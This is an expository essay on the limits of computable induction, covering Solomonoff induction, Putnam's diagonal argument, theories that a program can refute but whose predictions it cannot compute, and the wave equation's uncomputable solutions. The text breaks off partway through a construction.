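The Church-Turing thesis bears on whether the class of hypotheses is large enough. Suppose a hypothesis is a rule for calculating the probability of each observation from the earlier ones. If people can follow the rule, then by the thesis some program can carry it out, and dominance applies to it. The mixture therefore includes every hypothesis that anyone could state in this way, even those nobody has thought of yet.

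Solomonoff's class covers theories for which the prediction claim holds, but it leaves out theories that people can state but not calculate with. The imaginary law that puts a particle at K metres can be stated in one sentence, yet no program prints the digits of K one after another. If the data were those digits, no hypothesis in the mixture would get all of them right.

The figure of 347 also depends on the true hypothesis being in the class, which the thesis does not imply. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) distinguishes two claims. The original thesis implies that statisticians can use only computable methods. The claim that nature produces only computable patterns would need something like a physical Church-Turing thesis, which he finds hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability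 restrictions as statisticians". Hutter (2007) blurs the distinction when he remarks that finding a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church-Turing thesis. Such a system would overturn only the physical thesis, unless a person could reproduce its behaviour by hand.

One can use programs as hypotheses without believing that the world is a computer. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states that the machines are only part of the mathematical definition of a probability, and that the same probability can be defined without them.

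The preference for short programs also needs its own defence. Hutter defended it in a 2009 paper by assuming that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program with up to L bits. Adding bits that the machine never reads does not change what a program does, so a program of 20 bits has about 1,024 times as many padded versions as one of 30 bits. If both fit our observations, we are about 1,024 times as likely to be in the universe of the shorter one. The argument works if we grant both assumptions, but the Church-Turing thesis gives no reason to believe either.

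Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity plays any role in the success of Solomonoff induction. He proves that one can write the same family of predictors as mixtures with any computable set of positive weights, or with biased coins in place of fair ones, and then a program's weight no longer depends on its length in the same way. The predictions converge because of dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. The weights in an infinite list must approach zero for their sum to be finite, so very long programs get little weight under any scheme, but this does not imply that the shorter of two given programs is likelier.

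### What Turing equivalence leaves open

The argument from rules to programs allowed any Turing-equivalent language. The choice of language does not affect what programs can derive, but it matters a great deal once their lengths determine probabilities.

Suppose that on a universal machine U the shortest program for endless 1s has 20 bits, and the shortest program for ten 1s followed by endless 0s has 30. If we consider only these two programs, the probability that the next bit after ten 1s is 1 is 1024/1025. Now define another machine, V. If the first bit of its program is 0, V prints ten 1s and then 0s forever. If the first bit is 1, V runs the rest of the program as U would. V is universal, so it computes the same functions as U. But on V the program for endless 1s has 21 bits and the other program has one, so the odds are about a million to one that the next bit is 0.

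The odds have shifted by a factor of 2³⁰. V needs one extra bit to run a program written for U, while U needs at least 29 extra bits to run a program written for V. With fewer, U would have a shorter program for ten 1s followed by 0s. In general, an interpreter of c bits can reduce the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of up to 2^c. If the interpreter in the other direction has d bits, the two machines' odds between a pair of hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to 2^(c+d). When one interpreter is very short, as here, this is roughly 2 to the power of the longer one's length.

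Data can overcome a low prior probability. If one hypothesis gives an observation twice the probability that its rival does, the observation doubles the odds in its favour, so 1,000 such observations cancel a handicap of 1,000 bits. But the odds don't change while the two hypotheses make the same predictions. An eleventh 1 would refute the hypothesis to which V gives the most weight and bring V's predictions back into line, but another universal machine gives the most weight to eleven 1s followed by 0s, and another to a million 1s followed by 0s. As Sterkenburg points out, the predictions of two machines chosen in advance agree more and more closely, on average per bit, as the data grow. But for data that one already has, there are machines whose predictions differ by any chosen factor.

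Hutter concedes that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. He proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge at the front of the data, so that the string is long before the new problem begins and the choice among "reasonable" machines matters less. V is presumably not reasonable, but nobody has a definition that excludes it. Even ordinary machines are biased. In the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, an online post by Wei Dai, one reader notes that Turing machines favour theories about discrete cells, whereas Maxwell's equations for continuous fields first need an interpreter for continuous mathematics. Averaging over all machines would not help, because the average depends on how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that any class of machines with good properties for induction has to restrict those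 weights. It also cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that the same problem affects choosing actions, because any policy can be optimal according to some universal machine.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had in effect described another problem with Solomonoff's predictor a year before Solomonoff published. Putnam was criticizing the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted rules for the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap did not think a machine could invent theories, but according to Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), he believed that a mechanical procedure could in many cases calculate how strongly given observations confirm a given hypothesis.

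Putnam set two conditions on a universal method of this kind. Its predictions should converge to the truth on every computable sequence, and a program should be able to compute them. He proved that no method meets both. In Sterkenburg's simplified version, with a small margin for rounding, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take any predictor that a program can compute.
2. Compute, to within 0.1, the probability it gives to a 1 as the first bit. If the result is 1/2 or more, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
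3. Give the predictor the bits written so far, and choose the next bit in the same way. Continue forever.
4. The sequence is computable, because steps 2 and 3 are themselves a program.
5. The predictor never gives the bit that actually comes next a probability above 0.6, so its predictions never converge to the truth.

The margin of 0.1 is there because no program can always tell whether a computable number is exactly 1/2. Laplace's rule gives fractions, so it needs no margin. The rule first gives a 1 probability 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. It returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 0, and then falls to 2/5, so the fourth is 1. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is thus the simple alternating sequence 010101…. Adding this pattern to the rule as a special case gives another computable rule, which some other sequence defeats.

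Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument no program can compute it. Around 1970 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous, in a form that seems to avoid this difficulty. No program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else, but a program can list all those that programs can approximate from below, if it also includes defective distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. S is in this larger class, since one can approximate S(x), just as one approximates K, by adding the weight of each program once it has printed x. The mixture of everything in the class is then also in the class, and the diagonal argument no longer applies to it.

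Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter explains why approximating S from below doesn't let us approximate the predictions in the same way. A prediction is the ratio S(x1)/S(x), which can rise or fall as the estimates of both numbers rise. He proves that no program can approximate the predictions from below. Suppose a program could, and consider a sequence that begins with a run of 1s. The predictor converges on the sequence of endless 1s, so after enough of them the program will confirm that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2. The next bit is then a 0. More 1s follow until the program confirms the same thing again, then another 0, and so on. A program can carry out this construction, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely many times, which contradicts its convergence on every computable sequence. Leike and Hutter first proved the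 result in 2015 with a longer proof.

A series of estimates still converges to the prediction, but later estimates are not guaranteed to be better than earlier ones. Anyone using them must decide when to stop. If a rule settles that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it; otherwise, the procedure is not an effective method. If predictors may consult a solution to the halting problem, the same argument can be repeated at that higher level. Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method", and this seems right if a method is something people can follow. The Church-Turing thesis counts against the programme here because it implies that if no program can do something, no effective method can.

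### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the charge that its predictions depend on the machine by arguing that the predictors for different machines dominate one another, so each assigns probability 1 to their predictions converging as data accumulate. They answer the charge that nobody can compute the predictions by arguing that one can approximate them, for instance by limiting the number of steps for which each program may run. Solomonoff called his predictor a "gold standard" for practical methods to aim at.

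The philosopher Sven Neth argued in a 2023 paper that Sterkenburg's chapter takes up that nobody can give both replies at once. A computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, the one that Putnam's construction produces for it. A second approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The two then do not dominate each other, and nothing guarantees that they will ever agree.

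For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a coin flip, while another gives half its initial weight to coin flips and half to the sequence 010101…. If the data alternate forever, the second predictor soon becomes nearly certain of each bit, while the first keeps giving each bit probability 1/2. Sterkenburg's own observation makes the problem worse: any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of universal machine and limit on running time, so both of these predictors qualify.

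The approximations would converge if one admitted only those that give probability zero to the same sequences. But they would then all rule out certain computable patterns before seeing any data, and the method was meant to avoid such assumptions. A defender could also say that the uncomputable probabilities are the real ones and that the approximations are only estimates of them. It is hard to see what would make this true of a person or machine whose every prediction comes from the approximation.

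### Worlds that no program describes

So far the data have come from a source that some program describes. In his post, Wei Dai asks what happens if the world contains something uncomputable. He imagines an alien with a device that correctly decides the truth of every statement in some powerful logic. A simpler example from the comments is a box that answers halting questions. Suppose the box takes the programs in a fixed order and prints 1 for each one that halts and 0 for each one that does not. The hypothesis that the box is always right determines the whole sequence of its answers. No program prints that sequence, so the hypothesis has probability zero in Solomonoff's mixture, and no number of correct answers can raise it. A person would think the claim very unlikely, but could come to accept it after enough tests.

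The mixture predicts the box well even though it never gives any weight to the true account of it. To print the first million correct answers, a program needs only the number one million and the number of the first million programs that halt. It runs them all in parallel until that many have stopped, then prints 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Each number takes about 20 bits, so the program is only a few dozen bits longer than its fixed instructions. The mixture therefore gives the million correct answers a far higher probability than the 2^(−1,000,000) that coin flipping would give them.

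Other uncomputable sequences allow no such shortcut. Chaitin's constant is the probability that a certain kind of universal machine halts when its input is a series of coin flips. Its binary digits are so irregular that Solomonoff's predictor does essentially no better than guessing at them. But if one box prints each digit and a second box then repeats it, the predictor can learn that the second copies the first.

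Dai's second problem resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in twenty syllables". For any predictor, there is a smallest whole number to which it assigns a probability below some extremely small threshold. Dai thinks a proper version of Occam's razor should give this number a higher probability, because the description just given is short. Changing the predictor only changes the number, so the objection would apply to every formal definition of induction. One commenter replies that the description does not count because nobody can use it to compute the number. Dai answers that we cannot rule out that physics allows a device that finds it. The problem of the box seems more serious, because it does not depend on the view that every short description deserves a high probability.

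Hutter lists the computability of the world among his assumptions, but he defends a weaker-sounding one, that the world has some structure. He considers this at least as safe as assuming that classical logic is good for reasoning about the world. *The New AI* likewise describes Solomonoff's assumption of a computable source as apparently harmless. But a world can have a great deal of structure that programs capture and still contain a quantity that no program can compute, so Hutter's defence does not justify the computability assumption his theorems use.

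He also argues that continuous physics is no obstacle. One can list all points of space and time with rational coordinates and record whether a particle is at each, which turns a continuous universe into a single string. This shows that a string can describe such a universe, but an infinite string need not be computable. Physics might still give reasons to believe the world is computable, but they would have to come from the laws themselves.

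*Hutter's strong confidence in a computable universe* (fryolysis, 2023) opened an online discussion in which another participant suggested assuming nothing about the universe and claiming only that science is restricted to computable models. This is a better position, and Hutter's 2007 paper had already supported a similar one with a theorem. Let a predictor's loss on each bit be −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A coin-flip guess has a loss of 1, and a correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of 0. By dominance, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor on any sequence at all is at most b more than that of any computable predictor with a b-bit program. Compared with a predictor whose program is 1,000 bits long, its average excess loss after a million observations is at most 0.001 per observation.

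The theorem makes no assumption about where the data come from. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of exactly K, which no program can compute. Laplace's rule is a short program, and its predictions approach K as the tosses accumulate. The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a fixed amount, so it does nearly as well. This is an appropriate use of the Church-Turing thesis, which supports the claim that every human method of prediction is among the programs with which Solomonoff's predictor is compared.

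The rivals must work from the same data. The theorem does not cover someone who privately consults the halting box, because their method is not computable. If both sides receive the box's answers as data, the rivals include any program that uses those answers.

The guarantee also concerns total prediction loss in the long run. It implies little about a short series of predictions, and Sterkenburg notes that the predictor need not converge on every sequence on which some rival converges. Predicting well is also different from settling on the right theory, which learning theorists study as identification in the limit. A low total loss does not show whether the box really solves the halting problem.

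The most serious condition is that somebody must be able to use the predictor. The theorem compares an uncomputable ideal with computable reasoners, and no computable substitute can have the same guarantee. For any such substitute, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which the substitute's loss is at least 0.7 on every bit, while a program that implements the construction has no loss.

A program can achieve a weaker guarantee by predicting with a mixture of finitely many computable predictors, all given equal initial weights. By the same reasoning as before, the total log loss of a mixture of 1,024 predictors is at most 10 bits higher than that of the best of them on any sequence, computable or not. However, a finite list leaves out almost all of the theories that Solomonoff wanted to include.

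## A theory that a computer can refute but whose predictions it cannot derive

Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Putnam and by Mark Gold in the 1960s, is the study of which learning problems a given kind of learner can solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, it does not aim to provide the single method of prediction for every purpose that Solomonoff wanted. Learning theorists usually treat laws as programs, as Hutter does, but their methods have also produced a theory that a program can test even though no program can derive its predictions.

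### Laws as algorithms and scientists as programs

In 1975 Lenore and Manuel Blum described a physicist whose data are pairs (x, y), where x describes an experiment and y its result. The physicist wants a law that is "essentially an algorithm for computing the function f(x) = y". Case (2011) quotes this passage in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* as his reason for entering the field, and asks how else anyone could get predictions from a law. In one of his examples, x describes an experiment that sends particles through a diffraction grating, and f(x) is the resulting interference pattern. Quantum theory does not determine where each particle lands, but a program can compute the pattern.

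On this view, the scientist is also a program. *Incomputability at the foundations of physics* (Costa, 2013) describes one named after Robert Boyle, which receives the volume and pressure of a gas at constant temperature. Given the pairs (5, 2/5), (10, 1/5) and (20, 1/10), it prints the code number of another program, which returns 2/volume for any volume. By Gold's standard, a scientist succeeds if, after finitely many data, it settles on a single program that computes the right function, whether or not it can detect that it has settled.

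Even by this lenient standard, no scientist succeeds on every computable function. Costa illustrates this with two classes of functions. The first contains the functions that are 0 from some point on, which a scientist can learn by always conjecturing that the non-zero values seen so far are the only ones. The second contains the functions whose value at 0 is the number of a program that computes them, so a scientist only has to read off that number. But no single scientist can learn all the functions in the two classes combined.

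Writing a law as a program does not guarantee that observations can refute it. Case and Carl Smith noticed that if a conjectured program runs forever on some experiment, it makes no prediction there, and by the halting theorem no general method can distinguish this from a slow calculation. The conjecture is then wrong about that experiment, but people may never find out. The converse question is whether a program that can refute a theory must also be able to derive the theory's predictions.

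### Verification, refutation and decision

The answer depends on what counts as refuting a theory. Kelly and Schulte treat a hypothesis as a claim about an endless series of observations, each of which is a whole number or has a code number. A test method reads the series one observation at a time. After each it prints 1 for "true", 0 for "false" or a question mark for "no verdict yet". They define six standards of success:

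| Standard | What the method must do | Example of a hypothesis that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify with certainty | Its first verdict is 1 if and only if the hypothesis is true | A 3 will appear |
| Refute with certainty | Its first verdict is 0 if and only if the hypothesis is false | No 3 will ever appear |
| Decide with certainty | It always reaches a verdict, and the first one is correct | The fifth observation will be a 3 |
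| Verify in the limit | Its verdicts settle on 1 if and only if the hypothesis is true | Only finitely many 3s will appear |
| Refute in the limit | Its verdicts settle on 0 if and only if the hypothesis is false | Infinitely many 3s will appear |
| Decide in the limit | Its verdicts settle on the correct one | Exactly one 3 will appear |

A method can verify in the limit that only finitely many 3s will appear by printing 0 whenever a 3 arrives and 1 otherwise. If the hypothesis is true, the verdicts are all 1s after the last 3, but no one can be sure at any stage that the last 3 has come. Putnam and Gold introduced this kind of success in 1965. A method has to meet its standard on every series of observations that might occur, because a method that had to work on only one series could print the right verdict without looking at the data.

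The same standards apply to questions in mathematics. One can verify with certainty that a program halts, but can only refute the claim that it never halts, just as one can only refute the claim that all ravens are black. *Church's Thesis and Hume's Problem* (Kelly and Schulte, 1997), a later paper, is about this parallel.

A computer can refute some theories whose predictions it cannot derive, because comparing an observation with a prediction is not the only way to check it. The argument that refutation requires derivation depends on assuming that it is. Consider a theory that fixes every observation. According to this argument, a program with no prediction for some stage has to guess whether the observation agrees with the theory, and may guess wrong. A program that derives a mistaken prediction will never reject the theory on data that match the mistake, although the theory is then false.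 If the predictions are uncomputable, every program must fail in one of these ways at infinitely many stages, because a finite table could correct finitely many failures.

### An example from the halting problem

Kelly and Schulte's simplest counterexample, slightly shortened here, is a theory about two observations. The first can be any whole number x. According to the theory, the second is either 0 or a number of steps within which program x halts on input x.

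A program can decide this theory with certainty. It reads both numbers and accepts the theory if the second is 0. Otherwise it runs program x for the stated number of steps and accepts the theory only if program x has halted by then.

A computer cannot derive all of the theory's predictions. Suppose the first observation is 7. If program 7 halts on input 7 after 500 steps, the second observation may be 0 or any number from 500 upwards, so the theory makes no definite prediction. If program 7 never halts on input 7, the second observation must be 0. In general, for a first observation x, the theory predicts a 0 exactly when program x never halts on input x. No program can list exactly these values of x, because running it alongside program x on input x would solve the halting problem.

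This theory leaves many observations open, but it can be adapted to fix them all. The new theory takes the ordered list of all pairs of a program and an input, as in the definition of K, and predicts that the nth observation is the exact number of steps the nth program takes to halt on its input, or 0 if it never halts. To check a positive observation, a tester runs the program for that many steps. The tester can never confirm a 0, but it can keep running the program in the background and reject the theory if the program halts. Any observation that differs from the prediction eventually leads to a rejection, so the tester is certain to refute the theory if it is false, even though no program can compute all the predictions.

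This test would not work on the box that prints only a 1 or a 0 for each program. If that box printed 1 for a program that never halts, running the program would never expose the error. The number of steps is a witness that lets a program check an answer it could not have computed. One fixed program does all the testing, whereas Geroch and Hartle expected that testing an uncomputable law would require new ideas.

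### Predictions that arithmetic cannot define

Kelly and Schulte's main theorem concerns a theory whose predictions are much harder to compute than the entries in the last example. Those entries are uncomputable, but one can still define them in the language of arithmetic, which has addition, multiplication, "for every whole number" and "for some whole number". For example, a program halts if it has stopped after some number of steps. Each further alternation of "every" and "some" lets one define sets that are harder to compute. The theory's predictions cover every level of this hierarchy, so no single formula can define them. The construction builds on a result of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays about arithmetical truth.

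In a simplified form, each observation answers a yes-or-no question about a program and a list of inputs. The questions come in levels:

- At level 1, the question is whether the program halts on the list.
- At level 2, it is whether some number k exists such that, with k added to the list, the answer at level 1 is "no".
- Every later level refers to the level below it in the same way.

All the questions are listed in one fixed order, so each has its own stage in the data. Each answer comes with a witness. For a "yes" at level 1, the witness is the exact number of steps the program takes to halt. For a "yes" at a higher level, it is the smallest suitable k. For a "no", it is 0. A single whole number can encode both the answer and the witness.

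For program 12 and a list containing only the number 5, the level 2 question is whether there is a k such that program 12 fails to halt on 5 and k. If the observation is "yes, 3" and the theory is true, the level 1 answers must be "yes" for the lists (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 2), and "no" for (5, 3). The tester waits for these four observations and checks them. It also runs program 12 on (5, 3), in case the program does halt. If the level 2 observation had been "no", the tester would have checked the answers for (5, 0), (5, 1), (5, 2) and so on as they arrived, and rejected the theory at the first "no".

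If the data are exactly what the theory predicts, every check succeeds and the tester never rejects the theory. If the data contain errors, consider the lowest level at which one occurs. At level 1, running the program reveals a false "yes", a wrong number of steps, or, once the program halts, a false "no". At any higher level, all the answers one level down are correct. A false "yes" then comes with a k for which the answer below is "yes", and a false "no" conflicts with some "no" below. If the "yes" is correct but its witness k is wrong, the answers below show either that k does not work or that a smaller number does. The tester receives the answers it needs in a finite time, so it rejects the theory if and only if the theory is false.

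Without the witnesses, the series of bare answers is refutable only in the limit. A false "yes" at level 2 could go unrefuted forever, because there would always be more values of k to try.

The tester is an effective method, so a patient person could carry it out with pencil and paper. This refutes the second premise of the argument from rules to programs, that people can check a theory only if they have rules leading from it to its predictions. The derivation claim still holds, because people cannot derive the missing predictions by rule either. But the prediction claim fails for a theory that anyone could test. Case is right that nobody can extract predictions without an algorithm, so the theory would be of little use to an engineer who needed to know the next observation in advance.

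Kelly and Schulte admit that their theory is contrived. They ask whether any hypothesis of real interest to science has the same properties, and leave the question open.

### The cost of rejecting a theory at once

The tester is sometimes slow to reject a theory that the data already contradict. If the data contain a "no" for a program that halts after 10¹⁷ steps, the tester does not detect the contradiction until it has run the program for all 10¹⁷ steps. For the higher levels, it may also need later observations to detect that earlier ones contradict the theory.

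No program can avoid such delays. Suppose a program printed 0 whenever the data contradicted the theory, but did not settle on 0 if the theory was true. To find the hundredth prediction, one could run the program on each possible series of at least 100 observations until it printed something other than 0. That series would have to agree with the theory, so its hundredth member would be the prediction. The same method would give every other prediction, but the predictions are not computable.

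This is a difficulty for Bayesian methods, which update the probability of a hypothesis by conditioning on the data and so give it probability zero as soon as the data contradict it. Kelly and Schulte conclude that no Bayesian whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic, let alone computable, can assign the theory a probability that, on every series of data, approaches 1 if the theory is true and 0 if it is false. By the same reasoning, such a Bayesian has to give the theory probability zero from the start, as Solomonoff's mixture does with the hypothesis that the halting box is always right.

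A Bayesian can reply that the method still succeeds with probability 1 under its own prior. Kelly and Schulte mention this reply and let the reader judge it. It does not seem strong, because the one series that makes the theory true is among those the prior rules out.

Kelly later developed the approach in a book, *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*. One reviewer, in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, was "scarcely persuaded" that computability should matter as much as probability in testing hypotheses. That doubt is reasonable for a theory as contrived as this one. But Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, finds a drawback to computable Bayesian methods with much simpler data, a series of 0s and 1s printed by a program.

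Belot calls such a series self-describing if it starts with k 0s followed by a 1, and program number k prints the whole series. A simple program can learn to predict all of them. It predicts 0 until the first 1 arrives, then counts the 0s before it and runs the program with that number to predict the rest, so its only mistake is at the first 1.

No Bayesian program can learn all these series and also become confident of its predictions. Suppose its probability for the correct next bit approached 1 on each of them. One could then turn it into a predictor that always gives an answer, which is 0 when the program's probability for a 0 is above a suitable threshold and 1 otherwise. (Belot proves that there is always a computable threshold that the probability never equals exactly.) For each k, one can construct a series that starts with k 0s and a 1 and then always continues with the opposite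 of what this predictor predicts, as in Putnam's diagonal argument. Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to use its own number, so for some k, program number k prints the series that begins with k 0s. That series is self-describing, and the predictor gets every bit after the first 1 wrong.

A Bayesian program can match the simple learner if it only has to give the correct bit a probability above 1/2. In Belot's construction, the probability of a 0 starts at 1/2 and moves by 1/10ᵏ⁺¹ when the learner produces an answer after k steps of computation. The Bayesian then predicts correctly but is never more than slightly confident. Its prior also cannot give probability 1 to the series being computable, even if the Bayesian knows it is.

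Case reports a similar limitation for scientists who look for laws. Some computable functions take only finitely many values, the largest of which is the number of a program for the function. A scientist can learn all such functions by always conjecturing the program whose number is the largest value seen so far. Some of these conjectures may contradict known data, but the last one is correct. No program acting as a scientist can learn all these functions if its conjectures must never contradict the known data.

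### When only finitely many outcomes are possible

Kelly and Schulte's counterexample depends on allowing any whole number as an observation. If each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, then any theory that fixes every observation and that a program can refute with certainty has computable predictions.

Suppose the outcomes are 0 and 1. The following procedure finds the hundredth prediction:

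1. Write down all 2¹⁰⁰ possible series of 100 observations.
2. Run the tester on each, and cross out every series on which it rejects the theory.
3. If all the surviving series have the same hundredth member, print it and stop.
4. Otherwise, extend each surviving series by a 0 and by a 1, and go back to step 2.

The procedure never crosses out the series that the theory predicts, so if it stops, its answer is correct. If it never stopped, some series with the wrong hundredth member would survive at every length. These series would form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point, and by König's lemma such a tree contains an endless path. The tester would never reject the theory along this path, so the path would be a series of data that makes the theory true. But the theory allows only one series, which has the other hundredth member. The procedure must therefore stop.

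With infinitely many outcomes, nobody can complete the first step, and König's lemma no longer applies. In the theory that fixes the number of steps each program takes, if a program never halts, the tester can reject the claim that it halts after exactly k steps by running it for k steps. The tester can eliminate 1, 2, 3 and so on in this way, but infinitely many larger numbers always remain, so it never establishes that the program's entry must be 0.

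For theories that fix every observation, Kelly and Schulte's results are as follows:

| What a program can do with the theory | Finitely many possible outcomes | Infinitely many possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Refute it with certainty | Predictions are computable | Predictions may be undefinable in arithmetic |
| Decide it in the limit | Predictions are computable | Predictions may be undefinable in arithmetic |
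| Verify it in the limit | Predictions are computable | Predictions may be undefinable in arithmetic |
| Refute it in the limit | Predictions may be undefinable in arithmetic | Predictions may be undefinable in arithmetic |

No method can verify such a theory with certainty when more than one outcome is possible, because the next observation may contradict it even if all the data so far have agreed with it. Kelly and Schulte credit this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

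### How many outcomes a measurement has

Whether the counterexample could arise in a laboratory depends on which column describes real measurements. Case cites an argument by his former student Mark Fulk that laboratory records contain only finite strings and images made from a finite stock of symbols, never a voltage to infinitely many decimal places. One can therefore number all possible results, but there could still be infinitely many, because the argument sets no limit on a record's length. Costa goes further and gives every observation a fixed number of binary places. If the instrument's scale also has two ends, only finitely many readings are possible.

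The tree argument still works if better instruments increase the number of possible readings from one stage to the next, as long as a program can compute an upper limit on that number for each stage.

Counts and waiting times have no obvious upper limit, but an observer still receives them in small pieces. Someone waiting for an event sees at each second only whether it has happened yet, and a device that reports a large number has to print it digit by digit. Kelly and Schulte describe a way to code numbers of any size as a series of 0s and 1s, in which digits alternate with markers that show whether the number has ended.

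Suppose a device reports halting times in this way but prints digits without end for some program that never halts. The correct report is 0, but the tester never receives a complete number to check, so it never rejects the theory. The endless report is like the infinitely large halting times in the non-standard models of arithmetic. A tester that receives only digits cannot refute with certainty the claim that every number ends, so the theory is refutable only in the limit and belongs in the last row of the table.

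The counterexample therefore needs a guarantee that every report ends, without any computable limit on how long it may take. An experimenter who knew that the device always finished within an hour, and printed at a limited speed, would also know that only finitely many reports were possible. It is hard to see what evidence could show that every report ends without also giving such a limit. So for real instruments, a theory's predictions seem to be computable if the theory fixes every reading and a program can refute it with certainty.

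Many physical theories do not fix every reading, and the inference establishes less about them. If there are finitely many outcomes and a program can refute the theory with certainty, another program can list its predictions, but the theory may still be true only of uncomputable data. For example, suppose a box receives programs that print a single 0 or 1 if they halt. According to the theory, the box gives the same bit as the program if the program halts, and either bit if it does not. A tester can run all the programs and reject the theory as soon as one of them disagrees with the box. But no program can give answers that satisfy the theory for every program the box might receive. If one did, a second program could run it on the second program's own code and print the opposite bit, as in the proof of the halting theorem. A program can derive every definite prediction of this theory, but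 if the theory is true, no program can do what the box does.

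## The wave equation and the computability of continuous physics

The Church-Turing thesis concerns whole numbers and anything that can be coded as them, such as strings of symbols. Most physical theories use real numbers and functions of them. A sound wave, for example, has a pressure at every point of space, and no finite string can specify an arbitrary real number, let alone one for every point. To ask whether a program can derive such a theory's predictions, one must first define what it means to compute a function of real numbers. Using the standard definition, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards of the University of Minnesota proved in 1981 that the wave equation can produce an uncomputable value from computable starting conditions.

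### Computable functions of real numbers

The program for Szudzik's moving particle worked on intervals, and in the 1950s the French mathematician Daniel Lacombe turned this approach into a general definition. A function f is computable if some program converts intervals with rational endpoints into other such intervals, so that whenever the input intervals shrink to a number x, the output intervals shrink to f(x). For example, a program for squaring positive numbers can square both endpoints, converting the interval from 1.41 to 1.42 into one from 1.9881 to 2.0164. Kreisel's conjecture that every accurate physical model is computable uses this definition.

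The Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk gave several equivalent definitions. *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability* describes one of them as the most common among analysts. It requires that f turn every computable sequence of numbers into a computable sequence, and that a program be able to work out, for any permitted error in the result, how accurate the input must be.

Decimal digits would not work as well as intervals. If a program has to multiply 0.3333… by 3 and has read only 3s so far, it can't tell whether the product is below or above 1. A later 2 would make the product start with 0.9, while a later 4 would make it greater than 1. As long as the 3s continue, the program can't safely print even the first digit, so multiplication by 3 would be uncomputable. Turing used binary digits in 1936 but replaced them a year later with a system of overlapping intervals, as Avigad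 and Brattka (2012) recount in *Computability and analysis*.

Every computable function of real numbers is continuous, which means that small enough changes in x make only small changes in f(x). *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (Bacho, Selivanova and Ziegler, 2026) explains that this is because a program that stops can have read only a finite part of its input. Suppose a program prints f(x) to within 0.1 after learning that x lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The same information fits every number in that interval, so the answer must be within 0.1 of f at all of them, and f can vary by at most 0.2 there. A step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others is therefore not computable. If the input is 0, the program can never rule out that it is slightly negative, however many digits it reads.

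Many people would call a step function computable because its rule is simple. One way to count it as computable is to judge approximations by their average error instead of their largest error, since a series of increasingly steep ramps then approximates the step as closely as one likes. Each of these ways of measuring error uses a different norm, which is a measure of the size of a function and hence of the distance between two functions. Whether a wave is computable also depends on the norm.

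### Equations with one solution and equations with many

Most physical laws are differential equations, which relate quantities to their rates of change. The simplest kind gives the rate of change of y as F(t, y), where t is time. Suppose F is computable and satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which means that changing y changes F by at most a fixed multiple of the change in y. A program can then compute y by repeated substitution. The first approximation is the constant starting value. Each round puts the latest approximation into F, integrates the result and adds the starting value to get a better approximation. If y starts at 1 and its rate of change is y itself, the approximations are 1, 1 + t, 1 + t + t²/2 and so on, which converge to the exponential function. The integral of a computable function is computable, and the program can work out how many rounds it needs for any accuracy.

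In 1979 Pour-El and Richards found a computable F that does not satisfy the Lipschitz condition and for which the equation has no computable solution. Their equation has more than one solution from the same starting value, so it does not determine an uncomputable value and does not refute the prediction claim. The law allows several histories, none of which a program can produce, as in the theory of the box that receives programs and prints a 0 or a 1.

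### How a wave reaches an uncomputable height

The wave equation does fix a single solution. For a wave of height u in three-dimensional space, with units in which its speed is 1, it is

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z².

Suppose that at time 0 a wave is momentarily at rest and its height at each point x is f(x). For sound, the height is the amount by which the pressure exceeds its normal value. Pour-El and Richards (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, constructed a computable f for which the height at time 1 is not computable.

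Kirchhoff's formula, which gives the solution, shows how this can happen. Whatever reaches a point at time t started at distance t from it. The height there is the rate of change, as t grows, of

t × (the average of f over the sphere of radius t around the point).

If f is the same in all directions, so that it is a function q(r) of the distance r from the origin, then its average over the sphere of radius t around the origin is just q(t). The height at the origin is therefore the derivative of t × q(t), which is

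q(t) + t × q′(t).

The solution depends on q′, the slope of the starting data, and a computable function can have an uncomputable slope, as the logician John Myhill showed with an example published in 1971. In one dimension, the corresponding formula for a wave that starts at rest is ½f(x + t) + ½f(x − t), which contains no slope, so the solution is always computable.

A simplified construction produces the number K from the halting problem:

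1. Let ψ(s) be s(1 − 4s²)² for s between −1/2 and 1/2, and 0 elsewhere. This is a single smooth wiggle. Its height never exceeds 0.15, and its slope is 1 at the middle and no steeper anywhere else.
2. For each j = 1, 2, 3, …, shrink the wiggle by a factor of j both in width and in height, and centre it on r = 1. The result, ψ(j(r − 1))/j, is at most 0.15/j high, but its slope at r = 1 is still 1.
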